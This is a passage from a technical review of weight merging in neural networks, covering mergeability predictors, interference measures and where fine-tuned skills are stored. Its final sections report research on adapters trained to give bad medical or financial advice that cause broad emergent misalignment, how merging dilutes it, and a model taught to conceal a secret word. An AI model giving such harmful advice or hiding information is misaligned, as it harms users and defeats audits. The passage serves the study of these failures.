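The ratio is computed only at the first word-piece of the answer. Adapters trained on a template have learned how its answers begin, so their predictions there are far from the base model's. The template raised the ratio's denominator about 13-fold, from 0.025 to 0.32, but didn't shrink the interaction. For example, an interaction of 0.002 would be 8% of the smaller denominator and 0.6% of the larger one.

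With the template, individual layers created 1.7 to 1.8 times as much interaction as they did without it. Zhu calls this "expression gating", meaning that the interaction is present but is small in the output compared with the large change the template causes. Two other instruction templates had the same effect. A prefix of similar length without instructions and the unfamiliar chat template each raised both the interaction and the denominator.

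The masking depends on the number of tasks, since the ratio reached 0.82 in the same template when six tasks were merged. When only two experts are merged, a low ratio on prompts in the training format is poor evidence that they don't interact. Zhu recommends reporting the prompt format with every such measurement and using hidden-state distance to compare badly damaged merges.

### Removing the interaction

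If interaction between updates caused the collapse, removing it should repair the merge. Zhu calculated it from the hidden states of four networks, the merged one, each expert alone and the base:

$$I=h_{AB}-h_A-h_B+h_0 .$$

Subtracting $I$ from $h_{AB}$ gives the hidden state the network would have if the two updates' effects simply added up. In merges of code and safety experts, this subtraction removed about 19% of the interaction in the output. Changes of the same size in other directions made the interaction worse. When Zhu subtracted $I$ in an early layer, the later layers rebuilt it to about 99% of its original size, so the subtraction had a lasting effect only near the output.

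The same operation did not repair the collapsed merges of six tasks. Subtracting the whole interaction before the output left the code score exactly unchanged in all three runs. When Zhu removed it at every position in the text and every step of the answer, the score rose in one run and fell in the other two, ending between 0.25 and 0.39, compared with 0.89 to 0.92 for the experts. On the 7B model, subtracting the interaction recovered at most 4% of the lost performance.

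A network in which the six updates' effects add up exactly is therefore still broken, because the damage comes from the sum of the separate effects. The interaction ratio can't identify bad merges because it is calculated after subtracting that sum.

The finding applies most clearly to merges with large coefficients. Multiplying six updates by 1.5 and adding them moves the hidden states a long way, but Cao and colleagues also saw collapse under plain averaging, which shrinks each update to an eighth of its size. Zhu's intervention was also very large in the collapsed merges, where its length near the output was about twice that of the hidden state. Smaller subtractions did no better in those merges, which makes it less likely that damage from the intervention hid a real benefit. On the 1.5B model's code tasks, the base model scored 0.96, slightly more than the experts, so the scores can show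 collapse but not whether a merge kept what fine-tuning had added.

Zhu's results suggest that making the updates smaller or sparser repairs a merge better than cancelling the interaction between them. The two methods that kept the most performance both trim small changes, although Zhu didn't test whether trimming was the reason. In the 7B tests, lowering the coefficient from 2 to 1 reduced the average drop on code from 30.2% to 10.5%. But a smaller coefficient also weakens what each expert learned, so some skills may be lost even if the merged model doesn't collapse.

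## Predicting whether a merge will succeed

Researchers disagree about whether to predict mergeability for each model or for each combination of models and merging method. Rahamim and colleagues treat it mainly as a property of a single update, which would let a developer score an expert once and then merge it with anything. Zhou and colleagues reply that mergeability is "not an intrinsic property of a model" and also depends on the partners and the merging method. With 20 experts, the first approach takes 20 scores, while the second takes 190 predictions for pairs alone and another 190 for each additional merging method.

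### The partner-swap test

Earlier work had found that merged models tend to keep knowledge that several experts share and lose knowledge that only one has. Rahamim and colleagues tested experts that share no knowledge, using their PopQA adapters, each of which corrects a single fact unrelated to the others. They merged adapters that had a perfect mergeability score of 1.0 with groups of adapters at different score levels. The perfect-scoring adapters kept nearly the same accuracy in every group, and partners with higher scores did better than partners with lower ones. Rahamim and colleagues conclude that mergeability is primarily a property of the update itself.

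But an adapter with a score of 1.0 had already survived every one of its merges with random partners, so selecting for that score excluded any adapter that failed with some of them. The test does add information, because a random draw is unlikely to produce a group made up entirely of low-scoring adapters, but it covers only the adapters least likely to be sensitive to their partners.

An adapter with a mid-scale score of 0.6 kept its answer in six out of ten merges. The adapter, the question and the merging method were the same each time, so the different partners must have changed the result. The scores therefore show that some updates survive merging more reliably than others, and that for many updates the result also depends on the partners.

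The test also used only KnOTS, so it can't show that mergeability is independent of the merging method. When Rahamim and colleagues tried TIES and plain averaging, the distribution of scores changed.

### Twenty-eight measures on 190 pairs

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of CLIP, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, on 20 image tasks. They merged all 190 pairs of experts with five methods and recorded the mean normalised accuracy on the two tasks. Before merging, they computed 28 measures for each pair:

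- five compare the task vectors directly, for example by their cosine or distance;
- seven measure effective rank, which is low when the two updates lie mostly along one direction;
- six compare the singular values and directions of the updates, layer by layer;
- four compare activations in the last layer;
- six compare gradients of the loss, taken with respect to either the weights or the input image.

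No single measure predicted merge success well for every merging method. The best measure, the dot product of the activations, had a correlation of 0.57 with success under TSV but −0.08 under TIES. The cosine between task vectors never had a correlation above 0.08.

Zhou and colleagues therefore combined the measures. They rescaled each one to run from −1 to 1 and gave each pair a score, the weighted sum of its measures. They chose the weights $w$ to maximise

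$$r(Xw,\,p)-\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1 ,$$

where each row of $X$ holds one pair's measures, $p$ holds the pairs' normalised accuracies and $r$ is the correlation. The second term is meant to push unhelpful weights to zero, leaving a sparse predictor. It can't do so reliably, because shrinking all the weights together reduces the penalty without changing the correlation. The choice of measures therefore depends partly on when the optimisation stops. In practice the results were fairly stable. Ten runs with different random starts gave similar correlations, and all of them kept the most important gradient measure.

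To test the predictor, they left out one task at a time, fitted the weights on the 171 pairs that excluded it, and predicted the 19 that included it. The table shows the average correlation over the 20 held-out tasks, both with all the measures and without the six gradient measures.

| Merging method | ViT-B/16, all | ViT-B/16, no gradients | ViT-B/32, all | ViT-B/32, no gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
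| Task arithmetic | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Averaging | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| TSV | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| TIES | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| DARE | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

Squaring these correlations shows that the predictor accounts for only about 20% to 49% of the variance between pairs. The correlations also differed between held-out tasks, with a standard deviation of about 0.16. The predictor only ranks pairs, and when Zhou and colleagues fitted the weights to predict the accuracies themselves, the average correlation fell to about 0.15. On ViT-B/16, a small neural network reached a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.54 for the weighted sum, probably because 171 pairs are too few to train a network.

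Removing the gradient measures lowered the correlation most under almost every method. Removing the effective-rank measures raised the average correlation, by 0.02 on ViT-B/16 and 0.01 on ViT-B/32. Removing the other groups had smaller and less consistent effects. For example, removing the activation measures made almost no difference on ViT-B/16 but lowered the average correlation by 0.06 on ViT-B/32.

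### What gradient distance measures

The distance between the two experts' loss gradients had the largest weight. Pairs whose gradients were farther apart merged worse under all five methods and on both models. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as evidence that compatible experts have aligned gradients, but distance is a poor measure of alignment. If one gradient has length 10 and the other length 1, the distance between them is between 9 and 11 whatever the angle. The cosine between the gradients measures alignment, and its weight was less than a tenth of the distance's weight.

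A large distance may therefore just mean that one of the two experts has a large gradient, which would also put it far from every other expert. Gradient distance would then depend partly on a single expert, even though the study computes it for pairs. The experts were also trained for anywhere from one to 147 passes through the data, which could affect both their gradients and how well they merge.

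The evidence that each method has its own predictors is open to a similar doubt. The five most important measures were the same for averaging, TSV and DARE. Task arithmetic and TIES shared a different set of five, which included the distance between the task vectors. But for two experts, averaging is task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.5, and Zhou and colleagues ran task arithmetic at 0.3. Changing only this coefficient therefore moved the same method from one group to the other. TIES also used 0.3, so the two groups may reflect how strongly each merge applied the updates as much as how it combined them.

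### The gradient-penalty trial

Because gradient distance predicted failure, Zhou and colleagues tried to reduce it during fine-tuning. They added the squared length of the gradient to the loss of each ViT-B/16 expert and merged all 190 pairs again. The table gives the average normalised accuracy.

| Merging method | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 91.02% | 91.74% | +0.72 |
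| DARE | 95.63% | 96.28% | +0.65 |
| TSV | 98.18% | 98.57% | +0.39 |
| Averaging | 95.86% | 96.25% | +0.39 |
| TIES | 84.15% | 84.04% | −0.11 |
| Mean | 92.97% | 93.38% | +0.41 |

Zhou and colleagues call this a toy experiment, and the effect is small, whereas the choice of method made a difference of up to 14 points. They don't report whether the penalty brought the experts' gradients closer together. They also don't report whether it made the experts less accurate, which can by itself raise normalised accuracy.

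The gain has another possible explanation. A short step of length $\rho$ along the gradient raises the loss by about $\rho$ times the gradient's length, so sharpness-aware training also penalises large gradients. The new penalty may have helped by making each expert more tolerant of changes to its weights, without making any two experts more alike.

### How both results can hold

The two studies differ in almost everything that could affect the answer.

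| | Rahamim and colleagues' partner test | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Language model | Image models |
| Update | Small adapter in one layer, correcting one fact | Fine-tuning on a whole dataset |
| Merging | Many adapters at once, with KnOTS | Two experts, with five other methods |
| Outcome | Whether one answer survives | Mean normalised accuracy on both tasks |

The number of models matters most for the dispute. Let $y_{ij}$ be how much of update $i$ survives a merge with update $j$, and split it into three parts:

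$$y_{ij}=a_i-h_j+c_{ij} .$$

The term $a_i$ is how well update $i$ withstands merging, $h_j$ is how much update $j$ harms its partners in general, and $c_{ij}$ is the effect specific to the pair. The mergeability score came from merges with 50 random partners. If the partners' effects are independent, the average effect of 50 partners varies only about a seventh as much as the effect of one. Averaging therefore leaves mostly $a_i$, so the score will look like a property of the update even if $c_{ij}$ is large. This may also be why scores from merges of 51 adapters did not reliably predict merges of about five.

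Zhou and colleagues merged two experts at a time, so nothing averages out. But they recorded the mean result on the two tasks:

$$\tfrac12(y_{ij}+y_{ji})=\tfrac12(a_i-h_i)+\tfrac12(a_j-h_j)+\tfrac12(c_{ij}+c_{ji}) .$$

The first two terms on the right each depend on a single expert. A predictor could therefore do well by identifying fragile or harmful experts, without learning which ones suit each other. One could test this by fitting a single number to each of the 20 tasks, predicting each pair's result from the sum of its two numbers, and measuring the remaining variation. Zhou and colleagues don't report this comparison, so their results show that pairs differ, but not how much of the difference is specific to the pair.

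Each study also leaves out the other's main variable. The 28 measures do not include the base model's accuracy, which Rahamim and colleagues found to be the best predictor, and their study did not measure gradients. Mergeability probably depends partly on the individual update and partly on which updates are combined, but no study has yet measured how much each contributes.

### Variance across task vectors

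Avoiding a disaster may be easier than ranking ordinary merges. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, try to identify merges that will fall far below the base model, using only the weights. They first rescale the $K$ task vectors to the length of the shortest. For each weight, they then compute the mean change $\bar\delta$ and the mean squared change $P$. The variance of the changes across experts is

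$$I=P-\bar\delta^{2} ,$$

and they use this as their measure of interference. The coherence ratio, $\bar\delta^2/P$, is the share of the squared change that survives averaging.

| Two experts' changes | Mean squared change $P$ | Variance $I$ | Coherence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6 and +0.4 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| +0.6 and 0 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| +0.6 and −0.4 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

To turn the variance into a forecast, Lee and colleagues assume that each update is a shared signal plus independent noise. Averaging $K$ updates divides the variance of the noise by $K$, and multiplying the average by a coefficient $c$ multiplies the noise by $c$. With the measured variance, averaged over the merged weights, in place of the unknown noise, the score is

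$$c\sqrt{\bar I/K} .$$

They set $c=1/K$, so in a merge of two experts each rescaled update has only a quarter of its strength. They also merge only the feed-forward layers and keep the base model's attention layers.

Lee and colleagues tested 22 merges from four families of language models. Seven were destructive, meaning that their mean score over six benchmarks was more than ten points below the base model's or their perplexity on ordinary text was above 100. The other 15 scored above the base model or within about a point of it. They chose an interference score of 0.0019 as the threshold between the destructive and harmless merges among the first nine. The table lists all seven destructive merges and the harmless one with the highest interference score. The last column gives the result of the repair they propose.

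| Merge | Score (thousandths) | Base | Merged | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, Japanese and biomedical | 5.19 | 56.1 | 35.8 | 55.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, maths and code | 4.94 | 56.3 | 37.1 | 55.8 |
| Qwen 7B, maths and code | 4.25 | 68.0 | 49.5 | 67.8 |
| Qwen 7B, reasoning and code | 4.24 | 68.1 | 49.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen 7B, maths grading and code | 4.17 | 68.1 | 53.7 | 67.6 |
| Qwen 7B, maths and finance | 0.65 | 68.1 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
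| Qwen 7B, code and its instruction-tuned version | 0.19 | 68.1 | 39.3 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B, maths and chat (harmless) | 0.23 | 46.8 | 48.1 | 46.6 |

Five of the seven destructive merges scored above the threshold, and none of the harmless ones did. Lee and colleagues made 14 of their predictions before evaluating the merges, and 12 were correct. Nine of those 14 merges were harmless, so always predicting "harmless" would have been right nine times. Of the three collapses they correctly predicted, two had almost the same score as an earlier collapse and involved the same coding model, merged with a close relative of the earlier maths model.

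The third case is better evidence, because Lee and colleagues built it themselves. They continued pretraining one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, the score was 0.70 thousandths and merging the models did no harm. They then trained each model on about another billion tokens at five times the learning rate. Both models improved in their own domains, but the score rose to 5.19 thousandths and the merged model lost 20 points, as predicted.

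### What the variance score misses

The two missed collapses reveal a weakness in the score, since identical updates have zero variance however large they are. The coding model and its instruction-tuned version differ from the base in nearly the same way, so the variance between their updates is small. Their merge therefore lies about halfway between the base and the coding model in the layers that it changes. Its collapse seems to come from a barrier between the coding model and its own base, or from a mismatch with the unchanged attention layers, rather than from a conflict between the two experts.

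Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. The maths and finance merge scored 0.65 and collapsed, while the early Japanese and biomedical merge scored 0.70 and did not.

Lee and colleagues also tried other quantities in the same formula. Replacing the variance with either the mean squared change or the square of the mean change separated all 22 outcomes correctly, with a gap of more than 20-fold between the destructive and harmless merges. Low coherence was a misleading warning sign, because the destructive merges tended to have more coherent updates. In these merges, the size of the updates predicted collapse better than their disagreement did. The researchers made this comparison after they knew the outcomes, so a size threshold still needs testing on new merges.

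This is consistent with the weak correlation between size and mergeability in PopQA, because size can identify extreme cases even if it doesn't rank ordinary ones. The PopQA updates were all nearly the same size, while the scores of these 22 merges differ by a factor of more than 2,000.

A merge can also be harmless without being successful. Adding a general instruction-tuned model to the 7B maths and code merge reduced the score from 4.25 to 0.04 and prevented the collapse. This was probably because the new update was very short and the method shrank the other two updates to match it, which would leave little maths or code skill in the merged model.

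The repair similarly sets small average changes to zero and reduces the rest by a fixed amount, which depends on the variance in each layer. In the 7B maths and code merge, it kept 0.1% of the changes and 2.2% of the length of the average update. On a maths test, the repaired model scored 30.2, compared with 38.2 for the base model and 53.6 for the maths expert. It did slightly better than the base model on one set of coding tests, but it avoided the collapse mostly by staying close to the base model. The repair also switches off when less than a tenth of the variance comes from opposite signs. This was true of both missed collapses, so they went unrepaired as well.

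### A learned predictor

SimMerge, the system that Bolton and colleagues used to merge Cohere's models, learns from past merges which method to use. For each pair of models, it compares their predictions, activations and attention patterns on a small set of unlabelled examples, and measures the distance and angle between their weights. A small neural network then predicts the merged model's score under plain averaging, SLERP and TIES, and SimMerge uses the method with the highest predicted score.

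Bolton and colleagues trained the network on 240 merges of 7-billion-weight models. Each merge combined an expert on the target task with a model trained for something else. Averaging was best in 96 merges, SLERP in 88 and TIES in 56. They then tested SimMerge on 60 new pairs and measured how much of the performance gap between the other model and the expert each merge closed. SimMerge closed 65.0% of the gap on average, compared with 41.8% for averaging, the best single method. SimMerge did much better on maths (94.3%) and code (84.2%) than on multilingual tasks (46.9%) and tasks that use retrieved documents or tools (34.8%).

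TIES closed 83.3% of the gap on maths, but on multilingual tasks it left the merged model worse than the model that had never trained for them. However, Bolton and colleagues' formula for TIES applies it to the weights themselves instead of to their changes from the base model. This would delete small weights that both models need, so the results may not carry over to ordinary TIES.

The order of merging also mattered when combining three models. SimMerge's order closed 11 to 47 percentage points more of the gap than a random order with the same sequence of methods. SimMerge also worked without retraining on models with 111 billion weights, where its merged models scored 7.8% below the expert, compared with 12.4% below for the best fixed method.

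These tests were easier than those of Zhou and colleagues in one respect. The 60 pairs were new, but their models could have appeared in the training merges with other partners, and the four subject areas were the same. Bolton and colleagues also scored each merge only on the expert's task, so a merge that kept the expert's skill but lost everything from its partner would count as a success. SimMerge is therefore a tool for choosing how to merge, and we don't know how well it would identify models that shouldn't be merged at all.

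### What to check before a merge

The evidence supports starting with the checks that cost least and rule out the worst failures.

| Order | Check | Data needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same base model, and no extremely large updates | None | Minutes on an ordinary processor |
| 2 | Accuracy of the base model and of each expert | Labelled examples of each task | One evaluation per model and task |
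| 3 | Distance between the experts' hidden states | A few unlabelled examples of each task | One pass through each expert |
| 4 | A trial merge with a few coefficients | Labelled examples of each task | One evaluation per coefficient and task |

Lee and colleagues computed their statistics for a 7-billion-weight model in about two minutes. Their results support looking at the size of the updates as well as the variance. The exact threshold may not apply to other model families, to merges that include the attention layers or to updates that have not been rescaled.

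The second check shows which experts add too little to be worth merging, and which may need a larger coefficient because the base model is weak at their tasks. Hidden-state distance can then identify an expert very different from the others, though a small distance doesn't guarantee a good merge.

When there are only a few fine-tuned models to merge, a trial merge is more informative than any of the predictors. Merging takes only arithmetic on the weights, and a small test is enough to detect a collapse in accuracy. On a 200-question test, an accuracy of about 80% has a standard error of just under three percentage points.

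Prediction becomes more valuable as the number of combinations grows. Twenty experts can form more than a million groups. Someone who wants to compare many coefficients can use Hidekel and Raviv's forecast, which needs examples of each task but no labels.

Computing gradient distances requires labelled examples and a backward pass through each expert. On their own, these distances had correlations of at most 0.32 with success, so they are useful mainly as part of a fitted predictor. Fitting one takes many finished merges. Zhou and colleagues used 171 for each method, and Bolton and colleagues evaluated 240 pairs under three methods, or 720 merged models, before using SimMerge to make any choices. An organisation that merges models regularly may already have such results, but for a single merge, collecting them would take far more work than testing the candidates directly.

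## What merging shows about how capabilities are stored

In merging experiments, researchers delete, select and mix parts of what fine-tuning added to a network, then test which skills remain. They have used the results as evidence about where networks store skills. The survey *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) describes two rival hypotheses, one that knowledge is stored in separate regions of the network and the other that it is stored in the connections between components.

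### Deleting most of an update at random

DARE can delete a random 90% of an expert's changes without much loss. Almost any tenth of the changes will do, so this result doesn't show that the skill sits in a particular 10%. Random deletion works for the same reason that a poll of one voter in ten can predict an election. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) gives this kind of explanation, based on the law of large numbers.

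Suppose that an update changes a layer's output by the sum of many terms $\Delta w_jx_j$. After random deletion and rescaling, the expected sum is the same, and its variance is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j(\Delta w_jx_j)^2 .$$

The factor $p/(1-p)$ is 9 when $p=0.9$ and 99 when $p=0.99$. With 4,096 equal terms, the typical error is about 5% of the sum at 90% deletion and 16% at 99%. The relative error is larger if the terms partly cancel, so the method also needs the update to be small enough for the network to tolerate the noise.

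The failures fit this account. A maths model with 70 billion weights still worked after Yu and colleagues deleted 99% of the changes made by fine-tuning, but the versions with 7 and 13 billion weights did not. Rescaling the remaining changes was also essential. With 90% of the changes deleted, the hidden states of the 7-billion-weight model had a cosine similarity to the originals above 0.95 with rescaling, but only 0.68 without it.

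The size of an update also affects how much of it can be deleted. The programming model WizardCoder-Python-13B was fine-tuned from Code Llama, and most of its weights differ from Code Llama's by less than 0.0002. Code Llama was itself made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens, and WizardCoder's weights often differ from Llama 2's by more than 0.01. Deleting just 10% of the differences from Llama 2 cut WizardCoder's score on a programming test from 63.4% to zero. By the formula, this deletion adds over five times as much noise to the weights as deleting 90% of the differences from Code Llama would.

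Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, tested LoRA adapters trained to give bad medical or financial advice. Keeping the largest quarter of an adapter's changes preserved 86% of this behaviour in Qwen2.5-14B and 80% in Llama-3.1-8B, but keeping a random quarter preserved at most 1%. They conclude that the behaviour is stored in the large changes, which seems at first to contradict DARE.

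However, they apparently did not rescale the remaining changes, so random deletion also weakened the whole update. As a side effect, the adapters caused harmful answers to unrelated questions. Keeping a random 75% of the changes preserved 48% of this side effect in Qwen, and mixing in 25% of an unrelated adapter preserved 51%. At 50%, each preserved 1%. Random deletion without rescaling therefore weakened the side effect about as much as dilution did. When Zhou and Rodolà merged adapters with DARE, which does rescale, it was among the least damaging methods.

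A network can retain most of a skill with only a random tenth of the weight changes from fine-tuning, suitably scaled up, or with only the largest quarter of them. The skill is therefore not stored solely in either set.

### Masks that select a task's weights

A more direct way to locate a skill is with a mask, a list of ones and zeros that determines which changes to keep. He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Localize-and-Stitch*, trained a mask $\gamma_t$ for each task to minimise

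$$L_t(\theta_0+\gamma_t\odot\tau_t),$$

while limiting it to about 1% of the weights. On twelve language tasks with RoBERTa, the selected changes recovered over 99% of the experts' performance.

They merged the experts by adding only the selected changes and averaging them wherever masks overlapped. The merged model averaged 75.9% on the language tasks, compared with 67.5% for task arithmetic and 81.1% for the experts. On eight image tasks, it scored 79.9%, compared with 70.1% for task arithmetic and 90.5% for the experts.

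The masks for different tasks overlapped little. For most pairs, less than 5% of the weights selected by either mask were selected by both. The masks for four sentiment tasks overlapped more, and fine-tuning changed their shared weights in almost the same direction. This suggests that related tasks use some of the same weights, while unrelated tasks mostly use different ones. But two random masks of this size would overlap by only 0.5%, so even a pair at 4% shares about eight times as many weights as expected by chance.

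A good mask also shows only that some small set of changes is sufficient. Training the mask on labelled examples is itself a way of fitting the task, and other small sets might work as well. To test whether they do, one could delete the selected 1% of changes from the expert and train a new mask that must avoid those weights. If the new mask also recovers the skill, the expert stores it redundantly. If the skill disappears and no new mask recovers it, there is a much stronger case that the expert stores it in a specific location.

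Knowing where a skill is stored isn't enough to recreate it in full. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), whose idea of trained masks He and colleagues adapted, transplanted the selected weights from a fully fine-tuned model into the base model. The resulting models often did much better on unusual data. Retraining only a sparse set of weights did not bring the same benefit, so the values found by full fine-tuning matter as well as their positions.

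Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression*, applied masks to the sum of all the task vectors, $\tau_{\text{sum}}$. Their method, TALL-masks, keeps a weight for task $t$ when

$$|\tau_t|\ge\lambda_t\,|\tau_{\text{sum}}-\tau_t| ,$$

that is, when the expert's own change is large enough compared with the combined change from the other experts. For 20 image tasks on ViT-B/32, task arithmetic scored 60.6%. Adding back only the masked part of the sum for each task raised this to 90.6%, close to the experts' 91.3%.

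Wang and colleagues conclude that what the experts learned remains in the sum after merging, but the other tasks' changes prevent the network from using it. This is partly right, but the mask depends on the expert's own task vector, so it adds one bit of information about that expert for every weight. The 90.6% therefore reflects what the sum and the mask contain together. Simpler masks that kept the largest 10% of changes reached only 75.3%, so the choice of bits made a large difference.

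### Giving each task its own weights

If experts lose skill because they compete for the same weights, giving each expert separate weights should prevent the loss. Wang and colleagues tested this by randomly dividing an image model's weights into eight equal groups and training each expert by changing only its own group. The table compares these experts with ordinary ones after merging by task arithmetic. The last column is calculated using the base model's average of 48.4%.

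| Fine-tuning | Experts | Merged | Normalised accuracy | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 92.8% | 71.5% | 77.0% | 52% |
| Separate weights | 89.8% | 68.8% | 76.6% | 49% |

No two experts changed the same weight, so no change could cancel or overwrite another. The merge still lost half the gain. Every input passes through all the weights, so changes made for satellite photographs also alter the hidden states for digits.

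This result casts doubt on one explanation for why sparse masks work. He et al. argue that small masks help because they overlap less. But their merge of eight image experts also changed only about 7% of the network's weights, whereas the full experts together could change all of them. The masks may help more by reducing the number of changed weights than by reducing overlap.

Wang and colleagues also removed changes that their masks had assigned to no task or only one. This raised task arithmetic from 60.6% to 65.4% on the 20 tasks, so these changes hurt the other tasks more than they helped their own. The same step didn't improve TIES, which scored 63.4% before and 63.2% after.

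### Regions and shared subspaces

Other researchers look for patterns across many fine-tuned models instead of in individual weights. In *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models*, Gueta, Venezian and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa repeatedly on twelve language datasets, producing 280 models. They then grouped the models by the cosine between their task vectors, and the groups matched the datasets with 98% accuracy. In a second test, models trained on different datasets for the same kind of task also grouped together, with 90% accuracy. Ordinary distance between the weights did not produce clear groups, and the pattern depended on the models sharing a base model.

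The direction of an update therefore carries a lot of information about its training data. *Extracting information from fine-tuned weights* reports similar evidence. But the direction doesn't show where a skill is stored, because similar data produce similar gradients, which push the weights in similar directions whether the skill is concentrated in a few weights or spread over all of them.

Gueta and colleagues then tested random weighted averages of the models. Averages of models trained on one entailment dataset beat the individual models in 88% of comparisons on that dataset. Averages of models trained on different kinds of language task had a lower average loss over all the tasks than the individual models in 90% of comparisons. Because the researchers trained a new final layer for the task before each test, these results show that the averages' hidden states contained useful information,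 but not that an average could do every task without a new layer.

Gueta and colleagues found that loss rose quickly when they moved beyond the fine-tuned models instead of between them, and they conclude that good models occupy a small, bounded region. Two models in the same region can still have a loss barrier between them, as Juneja and colleagues found with copies of BERT trained on identical data.

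Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* that networks of one architecture tend to converge on the same low-dimensional subspace in each layer, whatever their task or random starting weights. They study over 1,200 models, including 500 adapters for Mistral-7B and 500 image transformers. For each layer, they put the weights of all the models together, subtract the mean, and use an SVD to show that a few directions account for most of the remaining variation.

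Models whose updates share a subspace can still have learned different things, and they may merge poorly. If every update to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix used the same 16 output directions, each update would still have 65,536 free parameters. Two updates could also use the same direction with opposite signs and cancel when merged.

The claim about random starting weights is the most surprising, because separately trained networks usually order their hidden units differently. The result is easier to interpret for models with a common base. Kaushik and colleagues also prove that using more models gives a more accurate estimate of the main shared directions. They point out that the theorem does not show that a low-dimensional shared subspace exists, and their evidence for one comes from experiments.

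The evidence for a shared subspace is stronger if new points in it produce working models. Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, fine-tuned an image generator over 60,000 times, each time to depict a different person. They modelled the resulting weights as a subspace, and each new set of weights they sampled from it gave a model that depicts a new person. But all of these models had the same base and learned the same kind of thing, so we can't tell from this result whether maths, programming and translation also share a subspace.

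### Shared knowledge lasts longer

Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, tested what happens to knowledge that only some experts have. They fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews and added artificial tokens to part of the training data as a shortcut to the correct answer. In one version, the order of two tokens determined the answer. Averaging models with different shortcuts preserved their ability to classify ordinary reviews but removed most of the shortcuts. A shortcut that both models had learned weakened only slightly.

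They found the same pattern with memorised text. They fine-tuned four copies of GPT-2 on news articles, some of which were in all four training sets. The memorisation score in the table is 1 for the original GPT-2 and lower for a model that has memorised the articles more.

| Models averaged | Articles only one of them saw | Articles all of them saw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
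| 3 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

Averaging is enough to explain this, because it leaves what all $K$ experts share unchanged and divides what only one of them has by $K$. It could also be why merged models lose the hard examples that experts memorise late in training.

Zaman and colleagues suggest that storage also matters, because models store shared knowledge in similar weights and unshared knowledge in different ones. They measured how much the models' outputs depended on the same weights, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. The overlap was 0.77 to 0.81 for ordinary reviews and 0.68 to 0.69 for different shortcuts. The gap is small and comes from only two pairs of models. The shortcut tests also gave the two models in each pair different inputs, which could itself lower the overlap. The models could therefore store different shortcuts in largely the same weights.

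Unshared knowledge doesn't always fade, either. Some of Rahamim and colleagues' single-fact corrections survived every merge.

Some knowledge may also remain in a merged network without appearing in its answers. Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, merged a general instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B with a maths or programming version. On standard tests, the merged models mostly scored between their parents. But simple classifiers trained on the last layer's activations could often recover more about word and sentence structure from the merged models than from either parent. Test scores were only weakly related to how much the classifiers could recover. A low score after merging is therefore weak evidence that the merge erased the underlying information.

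### Emergent capabilities

Zhou and Rodolà applied the distinction between shared and unshared knowledge to emergent capabilities, which they define as behaviours that fine-tuning produces although no one trained for them. Their main example is emergent misalignment, in which the medical and financial adapters gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They merged an adapter that had this side effect with either another that had it or a harmless one. The table shows how much of the side effect remained after merging. When both adapters had it, the merged model's rate is compared with the weighted average of their separate rates.

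| Weight given to the partner | Qwen2.5-14B, partner has it | Qwen2.5-14B, partner lacks it | Llama-3.1-8B, partner has it | Llama-3.1-8B, partner lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 25% | 84% | 51% | 86% | 30% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |

The two misaligned adapters had trained on different subjects, so what they shared was the side effect and not the training data.

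The side effect also faded faster than the trained behaviour when the partner was harmless. When the partner had a weight of 40%, the Qwen model with the medical adapter kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. Across four adapters and seven weights, the trained behaviour lasted significantly better in 22 of 28 comparisons, and the side effect lasted significantly better in none.

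Zhou and Rodolà point out that an audit of one adapter applies to the merged model only if the other adapters share the audited behaviour. Testing the merged model with general questions can also mislead, because the model may no longer give harmful answers to those questions but still give bad medical advice. A developer would also need to test the merged model on the subjects each adapter was trained for.

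They argue that the faster fading occurs because an adapter stores its trained behaviour more redundantly. They support this with tests in which they deleted random parts of single adapters, and the trained behaviour lasted better in all 30. But it might also last better because it is stronger. A model probably prefers a bad answer more strongly on questions like those it trained on, so the same weakening of the update would change its answers to other questions first. Comparing questions on which the model prefers the harmful answer equally strongly could separate the two explanations.

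Merging also could not create one capability in the study. An activation oracle is an adapter that lets a language model answer questions about another model's activations. One oracle was trained to classify activations, another to answer questions about hidden instructions, and a third to do both. Zhou and Rodolà tested whether the oracles could name a secret word that another model had learned to conceal, a task none of them had been trained on. The jointly trained oracle succeeded on 23.7% of prompts, the separate ones on at most 9.5%, and merges of the separate ones on between 6.2% and 12.6%.

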